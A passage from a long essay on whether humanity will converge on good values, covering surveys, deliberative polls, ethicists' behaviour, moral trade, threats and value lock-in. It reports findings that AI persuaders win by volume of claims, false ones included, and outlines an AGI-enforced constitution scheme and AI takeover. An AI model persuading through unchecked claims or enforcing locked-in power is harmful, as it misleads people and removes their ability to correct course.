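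These are among the largest changes. Across all 40 questions, time had a fairly small standardised effect on the spread (0.17) and an even smaller one on how far a given country was from the global median (0.05). In 33 countries with data from all three decades, values grew further apart between the 1990s and the 2000s, but the spread showed no detectable change between the 2000s and the 2010s.

Two of Jackson and Medvedev's examples illustrate different kinds of divergence. Between 2000 and 2020, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. The gap grew by half, but both places moved in the same direction, and the gap could close if acceptance levels off in Canada but keeps rising in Hong Kong. Australia and Pakistan moved in opposite directions on obedience. The share of people who called it an important quality in a child fell from 39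 to 18 per cent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 per cent in Pakistan. Only this second kind of divergence is much of a problem for Huemer.

These results also don't fit a simple theory that wealth makes people liberal. Income per person in Hong Kong and Canada was similar throughout and roughly doubled in both. Jackson and Medvedev found that richer European countries had more distinctive values, but they found no significant link between wealth and distinctiveness in Asia or Africa. Meanwhile, countries' values came to resemble their neighbours' more, with the association between geographic proximity and similar values rising from 0.16 in the first wave of the survey to 0.35 in the seventh.

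The surveys span forty years, a short time for judging a trend that Huemer traces over centuries, and they measure people's existing values rather than those they would hold after careful thought. They still show that people can become much richer and have far more contact with one another without coming to agree.

### Weekends of deliberation

Deliberative polls come closer to measuring the effect of reflection itself. In September 2019, James Fishkin, Larry Diamond and their colleagues brought 523 American voters to a hotel in Texas for a long weekend. The voters received balanced briefing papers, talked in small mixed groups with moderators, and questioned experts. A control group answered the same questions at home. Among Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants return to their home countries before applying to live in the United States fell from 79 to 40 per cent. Among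 Democrats, support for giving every newborn child a government bond fell from 62 to 21 per cent. A year later, the participants still voted differently from the control group.

Discussion can also push groups further apart. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie gathered about sixty people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, and had them discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions with others from their own city. The Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups mostly became more conservative, even in the answers people gave privately afterwards. Members of each group also agreed more with one another after the discussion. Jackson and Medvedev found a similar pattern among countries, with neighbours growing more alike as regions moved apart, though nobody knows whether the cause is similar.

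The difference between these two experiments suggests that the conclusions people reach by deliberating depend heavily on whom they deliberate with. It doesn't show which participants ended up closer to the truth. Moderation is not a sign of accuracy, since a mixed group in 1750 might well have persuaded an abolitionist to accept slavery under less harsh laws.

Ireland's Citizens' Assembly also had some influence over what happened next. Its 99 randomly chosen members spent five weekends on abortion in 2016 and 2017, and 64 per cent of those voting recommended allowing it for any reason. The government then held a referendum, in which 66 per cent voted to remove the constitutional ban. Supporters of the change think the process corrected a moral error, while opponents think it made one. The two percentages were so similar that the assembly may simply have reflected what the public already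 thought.

### People who reflect for a living

If reflection improves moral judgement, philosophers should be good at it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested this in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* without first deciding which moral views are correct. They gave people the same moral problems in different orders or with different wording. If a change that shouldn't matter alters someone's answer, something other than the merits of the case is influencing their judgement.

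The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In one problem, a disaster would kill several hundred people. Participants could choose a programme certain to save some of them, or one that would probably save nobody but might save everyone. When the options were worded in terms of how many people would die, 79 per cent of the philosophers chose the gamble, but when the options were worded in terms of how many would be saved, 32 per cent did. Among the other participants, the figures were 83 and 43 per cent.

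Participants also judged cases in which someone can save five people from a runaway boxcar by killing one person. In one version they divert the boxcar with a switch, and in the other they push a person in front of it. People who read about the switch first rated the two acts as morally equal 24 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for those who read about the push first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that the order affected philosophers less, even those who specialised in ethics or had expertise on these cases.

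Half the participants had to wait fifteen seconds before answering and were encouraged to consider other ways of describing each case. They took nearly twice as long, but this didn't reduce the effects of order or wording. An extra half-minute or so is very little time for reflection. The philosophers' years of training are a better test, though the cases are deliberately difficult. Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five kinds of framing, with slightly better results. Only one clearly affected moral philosophers, while two clearly affected laypeople, but the overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

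Even if philosophers have better judgement, they might not act on it. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Behavior of Ethicists*, combined 17 measures of how ethicists and other philosophers behave, from voting and giving blood to slamming doors at conferences. Weighting the measures equally, they found that ethicists fell short of common moral standards 30.1 per cent of the time and other philosophers 31.0 per cent. Some of these standards are trivial or disputed, and the measures would not show whether ethicists are kinder to their children.

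Meat eating is the most informative measure, because ethicists had stricter views about it. Sixty per cent of them thought it was bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 45 per cent of other philosophers and 19 per cent of professors in other subjects. But 37 per cent of the ethicists had eaten some at their last evening meal, as had 33 per cent of the other philosophers and 45 per cent of the other professors. Philosophers were therefore less likely to have eaten it than other professors, but that gap is much smaller than the difference in opinion. Schönegger and Wagner (2019) repeated the research with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) count that study as further evidence that ethicists behave no better in general, in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*

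Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, take these findings as a challenge to the idea that explicit reasoning has much influence on moral behaviour. The findings also fit Moorhouse and MacAskill's worry that people could agree about what is right without being moved to do it. But ethicists mostly study theory, and few took up the subject to become better people, so they are an imperfect stand-in for a society that wanted to act on its conclusions.

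Studies of non-philosophers give mixed results. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, people judged the same dilemmas on three occasions. Those who changed their answers the second time were more likely than others to change them again the third time, and people who said they had thought more or talked to someone accounted for only a small share of the changes. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, researchers secretly reversed some of people's answers to a moral survey, and many never noticed. The study suggests that argument may matter more than it would if moral reasoning only rationalised gut feelings, because the reversed answers should then have felt wrong. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* also presents evidence that reasons do more than justify conclusions people have already reached.

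### A class on the ethics of meat

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer's study of ethics classes provides the best evidence here that moral argument can change behaviour. They assigned 1,332 Californian students to discuss the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read an article, could watch a video, and spent 50 minutes in a discussion group. The researchers then looked at 13,642 campus restaurant receipts from 495 of the students.

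Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the meat group and stayed at 52 per cent in the charity group. *Yep, It Replicates!* (2021) gives a smaller fall for the same study, from 28 to 25 per cent of purchases. In a questionnaire about a week after the class, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group. Cokelet and Singer had predicted that the students would buy less meat. Schwitzgebel had predicted no detectable change, because of his work on ethicists.

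Later studies support the result. Jalil and colleagues found in 2020 that students bought less meat after learning about the ethics of eating it. In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer extended the experiment to 730 more students.

The argument may not explain the whole effect. All the meat groups' instructors were vegetarians, and some told their students so. The optional video showed factory-farm footage, which could have upset students without giving them a new reason to avoid meat. But the students were responding to the interests of animals that can't campaign, and they had nothing obvious to gain. This is a small example of the moral concern that Moorhouse and MacAskill fear will be missing when the victims are silent.

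The students also changed more than one would expect from the research on ethicists. Perhaps the effect of a new argument is strong for a few weeks and then fades, and most ethicists first heard this one years ago. The before-and-after figures can't rule this out.

### AI as mediator and persuader

AI systems could make deliberation much cheaper. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an early test of the "Habermas Machine", which uses the opinions of people in a small group to draft a statement they might all accept. Members criticise the draft, and the system revises it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The experiment used a 2022 language model, so it is weak evidence of how well current systems could do the job. Its main limitation as evidence about reflection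 would remain even with better models, because a group can accept a statement that contains an error all its members share.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, studied AI systems that tried to persuade people. In the first of their four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, then discussed it by text message with an AI system or a human persuader. The strongest human group were elite debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen the topics and been paid to research them for about eight hours. They raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something else. The AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Training against the AI did not significantly improve the debaters' results.

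The AI systems' main advantage was speed. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limits also reduced the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12, and this number predicted persuasion very well across the human and AI conditions.

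Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, so these results are not good news for reflection. People also couldn't tell the two apart. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up. One of MacAskill's conditions for a viatopia is deliberation in which better arguments win over time. In these conversations, persuaders succeeded by making more arguments, so the builders of the AI systems would have to make them truthful, and could instead use them to manipulate people.

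In the last experiment, an AI system competed with professional fundraisers to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and the fundraisers by about 7. AI persuasion can therefore lead people to do something they think is good, at least immediately. When Hackenburg and colleagues offered the same people another chance to donate about four and a half months later, they detected no effect from either. The changes in political attitudes also faded. Among people resurveyed after a median of ten months, the effect of talking to AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of talking to a human persuader from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

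### From days to centuries

Extrapolating from such results can support almost any conclusion. If the effect of talking to AI fades at a steady rate, the figures imply that it loses about 17 per cent of its remaining strength each month. A single conversation then leaves an effect of about a hundredth of a point after three years. But if people have one such conversation every month and the effects add up, their attitudes would eventually settle about 74 points from where they began on a 100-point scale. The second calculation is surely wrong, because people who already agree have less room to move. We can't tell from the experiment how wrong it is, since the experiment didn't test people who talk to persuasive machines for years.

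A small effect in an experiment also doesn't imply a small effect over centuries. Suppose that, in each generation, a society corrects a moral error with probability c, and replaces a correct view with a mistaken one with probability d. If these rates stay constant, the share of moral questions it gets right will eventually settle at

c / (c + d).

If each generation has a 10 per cent chance of correcting an error (c) and a 1 per cent chance of introducing one (d), the society ends up right about 91 per cent of the time and gets halfway to that level in about six generations. If both rates are five times lower, it reaches the same level but takes about 31 generations to get halfway. For a civilisation with millions of years ahead of it, the ratio of the two rates matters most.

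Most of the experiments don't measure corrections and new mistakes separately. A deliberative poll, for example, measures how many people change their minds, which includes both. If c and d are both 10 per cent, people change their minds more often than in either example above, but end up right only half the time. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's method can reveal some errors, but it can't show whether someone who answers consistently is right.

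The model also leaves out much of the history, in which children replaced their parents, campaigners built organisations, and governments passed laws that changed what people found normal. The Quakers' 88 years began with a protest that achieved nothing, so a follow-up after ten months would have found no effect. An experiment on a few hundred people also cannot reproduce the influence of the Haitian Revolution or the Royal Navy. For the long-run question, the most useful experiments would follow whole communities for decades and include moral questions on which the people affected have no voice.

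## Trade and compromise between people who still disagree

The surveys and experiments give little reason to expect whole societies to agree about right and wrong, but a great future might not require them to. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* suggests that a minority with the right values could get most of what it wants by bargaining with everyone else. It gives the example of a multi-millionaire who badly wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait on it. He may end up owning most of them despite having a tiny share of the world's wealth, because most owners would rather have his money.

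This possibility depends on partial convergence, in which a minority reaches the correct moral view and wants to spend most of its resources promoting the good. Moorhouse and MacAskill weight the minority's members by their power, and set its lower limit at about one person in a million, or 8,000 people today. They think partial convergence combined with trade is the most likely way to hit a narrow target. If so, who holds power and how those people bargain may matter as much as how well society as a whole reflects.

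### What moral trade is

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In its main example, Victoria is a vegetarian because she cares about animals, and her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to help the world's poor. Paul doesn't think animals matter morally, but he could give up meat with little trouble. Victoria cares about poverty, but not enough to give 1 per cent of her income for that reason alone. So they agree that he will stop eating meat and she will give the 1 per cent. Each makes a small sacrifice, and each thinks the trade makes the world better.

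People can trade even on an issue where they want opposite things. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. They realise that their gifts will roughly cancel out, and send both to Oxfam instead. The deal can make sense even if each thinks their own side's campaign is twice as effective as the other's. Rebecca would then value the two original gifts together the same as $500 to her campaign, so she should prefer $2,000 for Oxfam as long as she thinks a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to her campaign.

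Nobody will freely accept a deal they consider worse than no deal, but choosing between projects at random can sometimes make a deal acceptable to both sides. Suppose two campaigners each achieve 5 units of good, by their own standards, when they work alone. If they team up on one person's project, that person values the result at 12 and the other values it at 3. Neither will agree to join the other's project outright, but both should agree to toss a coin to choose the project, since that gives each an expected 7.5.

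Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul isn't secretly eating meat and that he wouldn't have given it up anyway. The two friends could each put down a deposit that they lose if they cheat, but contract law can't establish what Paul would have done without the deal. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligent AI to make contracts unbreakable and to find good trades with very little effort. Unbreakable contracts would prevent cheating, but it might still be hard to tell whether people would have done what they promised anyway.

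There have been few attempts at moral trade on a large scale. In the 2000 American presidential election, websites matched supporters of Al Gore in safe states with supporters of Ralph Nader in swing states to swap votes. In 2012 a site called Repledge planned to cancel out donations to the two main parties and send the money to charity, but it closed before anyone traded, presumably because of doubts about its legality.

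*Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (Pelc 2025), an early draft, reports a survey of about 4,300 Americans conducted before the 2024 election. Large majorities were open to deals like Rebecca and Christopher's, even over abortion, although people with stronger views were less willing. Respondents' main objections were that the other side would cheat and that principles shouldn't be for sale. When Pelc tried to make such deals seem normal by describing how legislators trade votes, people became less willing to make them.

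Saying yes in a survey is easier than giving up meat for a year. Pelc also points out that trade works best between people who care intensely about different things, and that political polarisation makes such trading partners harder to find. If everyone who cares about animals also cares about poverty, and everyone else cares about neither, Victoria can't find someone like Paul to trade with.

### Dividing up the galaxies

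Moorhouse and MacAskill think the gains from trade could be enormous in space. Suppose 99 per cent of people have common-sense values and would be almost completely satisfied if the Milky Way became a common-sense utopia. The other 1 per cent are total utilitarians, who care just as much about wellbeing in distant galaxies. If each group starts with a share of every galaxy proportional to its size, the utilitarians control 1 per cent of everything and achieve about 1 per cent of the value they think is possible.

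The utilitarians could instead offer their share of the Milky Way in return for the other 20 billion or so reachable galaxies. The majority would give up places it hardly cares about and have its home galaxy to itself. The utilitarians would lose only about one part in 20 billion of the value they hoped for. Both groups would get nearly everything they want, even though they still disagree.

People could also trade on other differences. Some may want resources soon, to help people now alive, while others don't mind waiting. Some may accept a claim to a distant galaxy despite the risk that aliens have already settled it, while others want a safe claim nearby. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse says compromise might also be possible between people who want the future to stay recognisably human and people who would welcome successors very unlike us.

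Trade might help beings who can't bargain for themselves. If most people are indifferent to the welfare of digital minds but could improve it cheaply, a minority who care could pay them to do so. This partly answers the worry that moral progress stops where victims can't protest, although the victims would still need someone with resources to care about them. Ord points out that a moral trade only has to be an improvement by the standards of the people making it.

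### When both sides want more of everything

The deal over the galaxies works because the majority has little use for most of them. Moorhouse and MacAskill think far more people may eventually want them, either because long reflection changes their values or because they have become so rich that the only desires they have left are the hardest to satisfy. If the majority came to want 20 billion galaxies full of shrines, every galaxy it sold would be a loss, and the utilitarians would have nothing to offer that the majority valued more than the utilitarians did. On a linear view, the value of the future would then depend mainly on what share of resources the people with the right values had before any trade.

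That share might be larger than their share of the population, because altruists are more likely than other people to care about distant galaxies at all. Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that if one person in N has the right altruistic preferences, such people will make up about 10 in N of those with roughly linear preferences. If one person in a million has them, the share is 0.001 per cent. On a linear view, a mostly great future requires the share to reach a half, so about one person in twenty would need to have them.

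Two groups that disagree can both gain from compromise if their views are resource-compatible, meaning that the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. Suppose one group cares only about bliss, the other cares mainly about wisdom, and each controls half of the galaxies. If they keep to their own halves, each gets 50 per cent of what it wants. If they instead fill every galaxy with minds that are 90 per cent as blissful and 90 per cent as wise as possible, each gets 90 per cent. Moorhouse and MacAskill call such minds a "hybrid good".

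They doubt that hybrid goods will help much when both views are linear. If the best ways to produce bliss and wisdom are both extremely specific, minds that combine them may be only 10 per cent as good as the best on either view, and both groups will keep to their own halves. Having similar values doesn't necessarily help either. For example, Annie and Bob both think worship is the most important thing, but they worship different gods and agree that nobody can worship both at once. Either of them could probably make a better deal with Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment, than with each other.

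Even people with linear and incompatible preferences may all care slightly about something else. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* calls something a moral public good if many people want it to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Let xᵢ be what person i spends on their own favourite project and y what everyone together spends on the public good, and suppose that person's utility is

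uᵢ = xᵢ + m × y.

If m is 0.001, each person values a dollar spent on the public good a thousandth as much as a dollar spent on their own project, so nobody would pay for it alone. But if 10,000 people each move a dollar to it, each loses $1 of value and gains $10. With 500 people, each would gain only $0.50, so there would be no deal. In general, a deal needs at least 1/m people.

Each person would do even better by letting the other 9,999 pay, so a deal like this needs a government or an enforceable contract. The deal also may not produce what is best, because something everyone likes a little could be worth far less, on the correct view, than something only a few people want.

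Tomasik (2013) argued in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that people with different values may do better in expectation by compromising than by fighting for everything. If a war between two equal sides would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over, each can expect 40 per cent of the original total from fighting and 50 per cent from an even split. But an even split would still leave each side with only half of what it wants.

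### Threats

Bargaining can also reward people for threatening to do harm. Ord describes a mild case, in which a man who thinks animals don't matter starts eating meat in the hope that someone will pay him to stop. Ord expected such problems to be limited, because people would stop making offers that backfired. But withholding offers doesn't help against someone who announces, without waiting for one, that he will mistreat animals unless people who care about them pay him.

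If people pay someone who threatens them, he can spend the money on things they consider worthless. If they refuse, he may carry out the threat. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that people with the right values would be less willing than others to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to people who do, even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

The damage from threats that people carry out depends on how heavily bad things count against good ones. Suppose 1 per cent of all resources goes into producing the worst things possible, and the other 99 per cent into producing the best. If goods and bads weigh equally, the future is worth 99 − 1, or 98 per cent of the maximum. If bads weigh a hundred times as much, it is worth 99 − 100, or −1 per cent of the maximum.

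A law against such threats would have to go further than the blackmail and extortion laws most countries already have, which mostly cover harm to the person being threatened. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that existing legal systems don't rule out every threat that could destroy value. They think it may be very hard to define objectively which threats to ban, though they admit they haven't looked closely at the subject. There is little public writing on it, partly because researchers worry that discussing threats could encourage them.

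### Which moral views trade would satisfy

How much trade could achieve therefore depends on which moral view is correct. The table gives Moorhouse and MacAskill's rough judgements about whether trade would lead to a mostly great future, assuming nothing else prevents it.

| If the correct view is | and people carry out some threats | and nobody can make such threats |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded, with one ceiling on the balance of goods over bads, and bads don't weigh heavily | Likely | Likely |
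| The same, but bads weigh heavily | Unlikely | Likely |
| Bounded, with separate limits for goods and bads | Unlikely, and perhaps worse than nothing | Likely |
| Unbounded, and bads don't weigh heavily | Uncertain, and unlikely unless other people's views are unusually resource-compatible | Much the same |
| Unbounded, and bads weigh heavily | Unlikely | Unlikely without resource-compatibility |

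Threats are especially damaging if goods and bads have separate limits. In the earlier made-up example, one star system of misery halved the future's value. If carrying out threats filled 1 per cent of the reachable star systems with misery, the bads would almost cancel out the goods, however wonderful the other 99 per cent was.

Trade helps most with moral views that take few resources to satisfy but require something nobody else would provide. If the correct view requires just one star system populated by some unusual kind of mind, a tiny minority could probably get it through trade. For this reason, Moorhouse and MacAskill recommend giving a small fraction of all resources to easily satisfied views. They also recommend trying hard to prevent threats, even if that means large sacrifices.

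The possibility of trade has made MacAskill more optimistic about the long-run future, but still not very optimistic. In *What We Owe the Future*, he estimated that if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1 per cent of what it could be. The arguments in *Convergence and Compromise* first raised his estimate to close to 10 per cent. After studying them in more depth, he revised it to between 5 and 10 per cent. In a summary, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, he says partial convergence and trade are enough to put the figure comfortably above 1 per cent, at least if we set aside the risk of futures with vast amounts of suffering.

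### How many people hold power

People with the right values can't trade if none of them has any power. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* models this with three kinds of powerholder. "Bodhisattvas" have the right values and want to use as much of the universe as possible to promote those values. "Rivals" want the same resources for something incompatible. "Easygoers", who are much more common, care only about places near home. If the bodhisattvas and rivals divide the distant galaxies equally per head, the future achieves B/(B + R) of its possible value, where B and R are the numbers of bodhisattvas and rivals.

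Let p be the chance that any given powerholder is a bodhisattva and q the chance that they are a rival. With N powerholders drawn at random, the expected fraction works out as

p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)ᴺ].

The first part is the bodhisattvas' expected share if anyone wants the distant galaxies, and the second is the chance that someone does. If p and q are both 1 in 10,000, the expected value is about 0.1 per cent of the maximum with ten powerholders, 9 per cent with a thousand, and 43 per cent with ten thousand. It levels off at 50 per cent as the number of powerholders grows further.

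Having more powerholders also raises the chance of including someone who would destroy everything. If one person in a million would do so and had the means, the chance of having at least one such person is about 1 per cent among 10,000 powerholders and 63 per cent among a million. Forethought thinks it is fairly unlikely that one person could ever do this much damage. After weighing these and other effects, it estimates that the best number of powerholders is between 10,000 and a million, but suggests the true figure is probably higher because the model leaves out fairness and the bad character of many people who seize power.

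The model also assumes that powerholders differ as much as people chosen at random. A group that takes power together would probably be much more alike, so a thousand colleagues might give little more variety than a handful of strangers. The exact numbers depend on guesses about p and q, but across a wide range of them, rule by ten people looks much worse than rule by ten thousand.

### The rules of bargaining

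Spreading power widely won't help a minority if the majority can ban what the minority wants. Most rich countries prohibit MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which most people don't value but a minority values highly. Someone who thinks pleasure is all that matters might say that these countries have banned some of the most valuable goods available. A future majority could likewise outlaw the most valuable kinds of experience in every galaxy, including galaxies it never intends to visit. The minority might be able to buy an exemption, but only if the rules allowed someone to sell one.

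The rules also affect whether a vote measures what people want or what they believe is right. Imagine a hundred citizens deciding whether companies may own digital minds. Sixty want cheap digital servants, but seventy believe that owning such minds is wrong. A rule designed to satisfy as many preferences as possible would allow companies to own them, while a rule designed to combine moral judgements would forbid it. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention the Kemeny–Young method as an example of the second kind. Voters rank the options, and the method picks the overall ranking that has the fewest disagreements with theirs, counted over every pair of options.

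Combining judgements only helps if the judgements are good. If 101 people vote independently on a yes-or-no question and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time, but if each has a 40 per cent chance, that falls to about 2 per cent. People may also vote to show loyalty to their group, and then the result is poor evidence of what they want or believe.

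The minority would do best to bargain early. While people are still fairly poor by future standards, many would happily trade away distant galaxies for comfort and long lives. Once they have these, they may want the galaxies too and demand far more for them. But early on, the minority may not yet have worked out what to ask for.

One way around this is to acquire resources before deciding how to use them. Moorhouse and MacAskill mostly imagine people bargaining before they settle space, by trading claims on resources that nobody can reach yet. A group could acquire a claim to a million galaxies and then spend centuries working out what to do with them.

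### How much reflection trade still needs

Trade reduces the number of people who need to find the right values, but some people still have to find them. *The value of moral diversity* estimates how common such people are by multiplying three guesses. Between 0.1 and 50 per cent of people might be committed enough to doing good, 10 to 50 per cent of those might reflect in the right way, and 1 to 100 per cent of those might start from the right intuitions. The result ranges from one person in a million to one in four. At the lower end, a world of 8 billion people would have about 8,000 such people, and few of them might hold any power.

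In the model of bodhisattvas and rivals, better reflection matters most once many people share power. With a million powerholders and equal numbers of bodhisattvas and rivals, adding more people leaves the expected value at 50 per cent. If better reflection made bodhisattvas ten times as common and left the number of rivals unchanged, the expected value would rise to 91 per cent. But reflection might just as easily produce more rivals, since rivals have also come to care about distant galaxies. If both groups became ten times as common, the expected value would remain 50 per cent.

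Powerholders can also improve one another's reflection. Forethought suggests that most of the benefit of having equals who argue back comes from increasing the number of rulers from one to between ten and a hundred. A larger group is more likely to include someone who champions a rare moral view and might develop it well enough to persuade the others. This would matter a great deal if most people had entirely overlooked some kind of value, but it only works if the powerholders keep talking to people who disagree with them.

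A few people who find the right values can't choose the rules of bargaining by themselves, so many others have to see why they should outlaw destructive threats, share power widely and leave room for things they don't personally value. They can see this without agreeing about what is best, and each group has a selfish reason to want protection in case it ends up in the minority. But they need to work it out before the important bargains begin, because a majority that hasn't thought about it could easily adopt rules that forbid anyone from buying a distant galaxy.

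## Whether a reflective process can last and stay in charge

Rules that share power widely and outlaw destructive threats will affect the far future only if they last. The same is true of a good reflective process and anything else it achieves. Few institutions have lasted long. The laws of Babylon mattered a great deal to Babylonians, but nobody can tell whether different laws would have made life today better or worse.

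### The wash-out objection

Some people who care about the long-run future conclude that the effects of nearly everything we do now will fade. Suppose a reform makes each year better by one unit, but the benefit shrinks by 1 per cent a year as later events undo it. The total benefit is about 100 units, whether civilisation lasts ten thousand years or ten billion. Extinction seems different, because a species that dies out this century will still be extinct in a billion years. On this view, people should work on survival and not try to influence how well later generations reflect.

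MacAskill answers the objection in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), where he first questions how special extinction is. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he puts the chance of aliens settling our part of the cosmos at around 50 per cent. If both chances are exactly half, there is only a one-in-four chance that human extinction would leave this region empty. So someone who expects all civilisations to be equally good should value preventing extinction about 75 per cent less than they would if nothing could replace us. To value it more, they have to predict that a human civilisation would be better than its replacements, and the objection was that nobody can make such predictions.

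AI takeover raises the same difficulty, because AI systems that killed or disempowered humanity would probably build their own civilisation. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that someone who thinks only extinction has lasting effects should try to keep some human-originating civilisation going, even one made up entirely of machines. They would therefore have no long-term reason to work on AI alignment.

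A determined sceptic could accept all of this and conclude that hardly anything we do predictably improves the far future. To answer that sceptic, we need an example of something other than extinction that would last.

### Horizons and basins

Cotton-Barratt accepts much of the objection. People's specific plans extend only as far as what he calls the planning horizon. This comes well before the foresight horizon, beyond which people mostly can't predict what difference their actions will make.

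The exceptions are basins of attraction, which are sets of states that a system tends not to leave. Someone who sees a marble roll into a bowl can predict where it will be tomorrow without tracing its path. Extinction is one such basin, and Cotton-Barratt thinks good reflective governance is another. The people running a good process would want capable successors, so they would protect the process, improve it and steer it away from traps. If he is right, people can influence the very far future by making the world more likely to enter this basin before the foresight horizon, without having to predict what happens afterwards.

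The argument gives people a motive to preserve a good process, but they could still fail. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each century that some group captures the process or that it slowly decays. The process has a 37 per cent chance of lasting ten thousand years, and less than one chance in twenty thousand of lasting a hundred thousand. If the risk starts at 1 per cent but halves every century, the chance of lasting forever is about 98 per cent. The process is a true basin only if the risk keeps falling quickly enough. A society that studies its own failures might achieve this, but Cotton-Barratt doesn't show that it would.

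Bad regimes have the same motive, and Cotton-Barratt says we shouldn't expect to escape from a thoughtful paperclipper or a reflective dictatorship either. They may even have an easier task, because the paperclipper only has to keep one goal fixed, whereas a reflective society has to keep changing its mind without losing the ability to tell an improvement from a corruption. For example, its scholars might conclude, after long study, that public debate does more harm than good, and put an end to it. This would look like another correction at the time, but if it were a mistake, people could no longer use public debate to point that out.

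In the past, bad regimes had a weakness that partly made up for this. Rulers who can't admit mistakes are more likely to be ruined by one, at least while they face rivals and surprises, but future technology might remove both.

### How values could become permanent

MacAskill argues that an effect escapes the wash-out objection if it could easily not have happened, lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably changes the future's expected value. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman say that a feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards. Neither account requires society to stop changing. A world led by the United States after the arrival of superintelligence might change its form of government many times and still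 be on a different path from a world led by China.

History has been full of change, but MacAskill compares it to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins and still ends up in one slot. Past rulers couldn't fix the future because they died, couldn't choose the values of the next generation, and couldn't build institutions that would reliably carry out their wishes. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove these limits. As MacAskill retells the argument, a dominant country or alliance could proceed as follows:

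1. It writes a constitution, which can be very complex.
2. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
3. It gives the AGI the power to enforce it, for example by designing all military and police robots to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from building robots that don't.
4. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single accident can destroy them all.
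5. As the working systems learn and change, it reloads the original AGI to check that they still have the same goal.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to tell the Supreme Court what they meant by the Constitution. Two rival powers could bind themselves to a treaty in much the same way if each could verify what the other's machines were built to do.

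The storage step is easier than it sounds because digital files can be copied and repaired. Suppose that each bit of a file has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in any year. A single copy of that bit has a 63 per cent chance of flipping at least once in a million years. If a machine compares three copies every year and repairs any that differs from the other two, the chance of a lasting error over the same period is about three in a million, assuming the copies fail independently. With five copies, it is about one in a hundred billion.

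Keeping the text intact doesn't guarantee that anyone applies it as its founders intended. The second step is the most likely to fail, because nobody yet knows how to give an AGI a complicated goal reliably, and the later checks are only as good as the original. Holden Karnofsky's "most important century" essays relied on the possibility of societies that stay stable for billions of years. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he named this possibility as one of his weakest points and called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

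A reflective society would also need to use the fifth step carefully. An AGI given the moral beliefs of 1750 as its goal would have reported the abolition of slavery as an error. The founders would have to protect a procedure rather than a set of conclusions, for example by guaranteeing open debate and preventing any group from ending it. MacAskill allows for this, since the values he expects to persist include rules for how values should change.

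Most of the other mechanisms he describes could also either protect a reflective process or end it, though he concentrates on the dangers.

| Development | How it could protect reflection | How it could end reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Very long lives | People who remember why the safeguards exist are still there to defend them | Rulers no longer die and make way for others |
| Designing new minds | Designers create minds that care about finding their own errors | Designers create minds that endorse whatever the designers believe |
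| Precise self-modification | People weaken their own biases | Believers make themselves unable to doubt |
| Technological maturity, with nothing important left to invent | No new weapon can overturn a good constitution | No new invention can overturn a tyranny |
| Concentrated power | One authority can stop destructive competition | One authority faces no rivals or critics |
| Strong defences | Communities can think without fear of conquest | The first owners keep their territory whatever they do with it |

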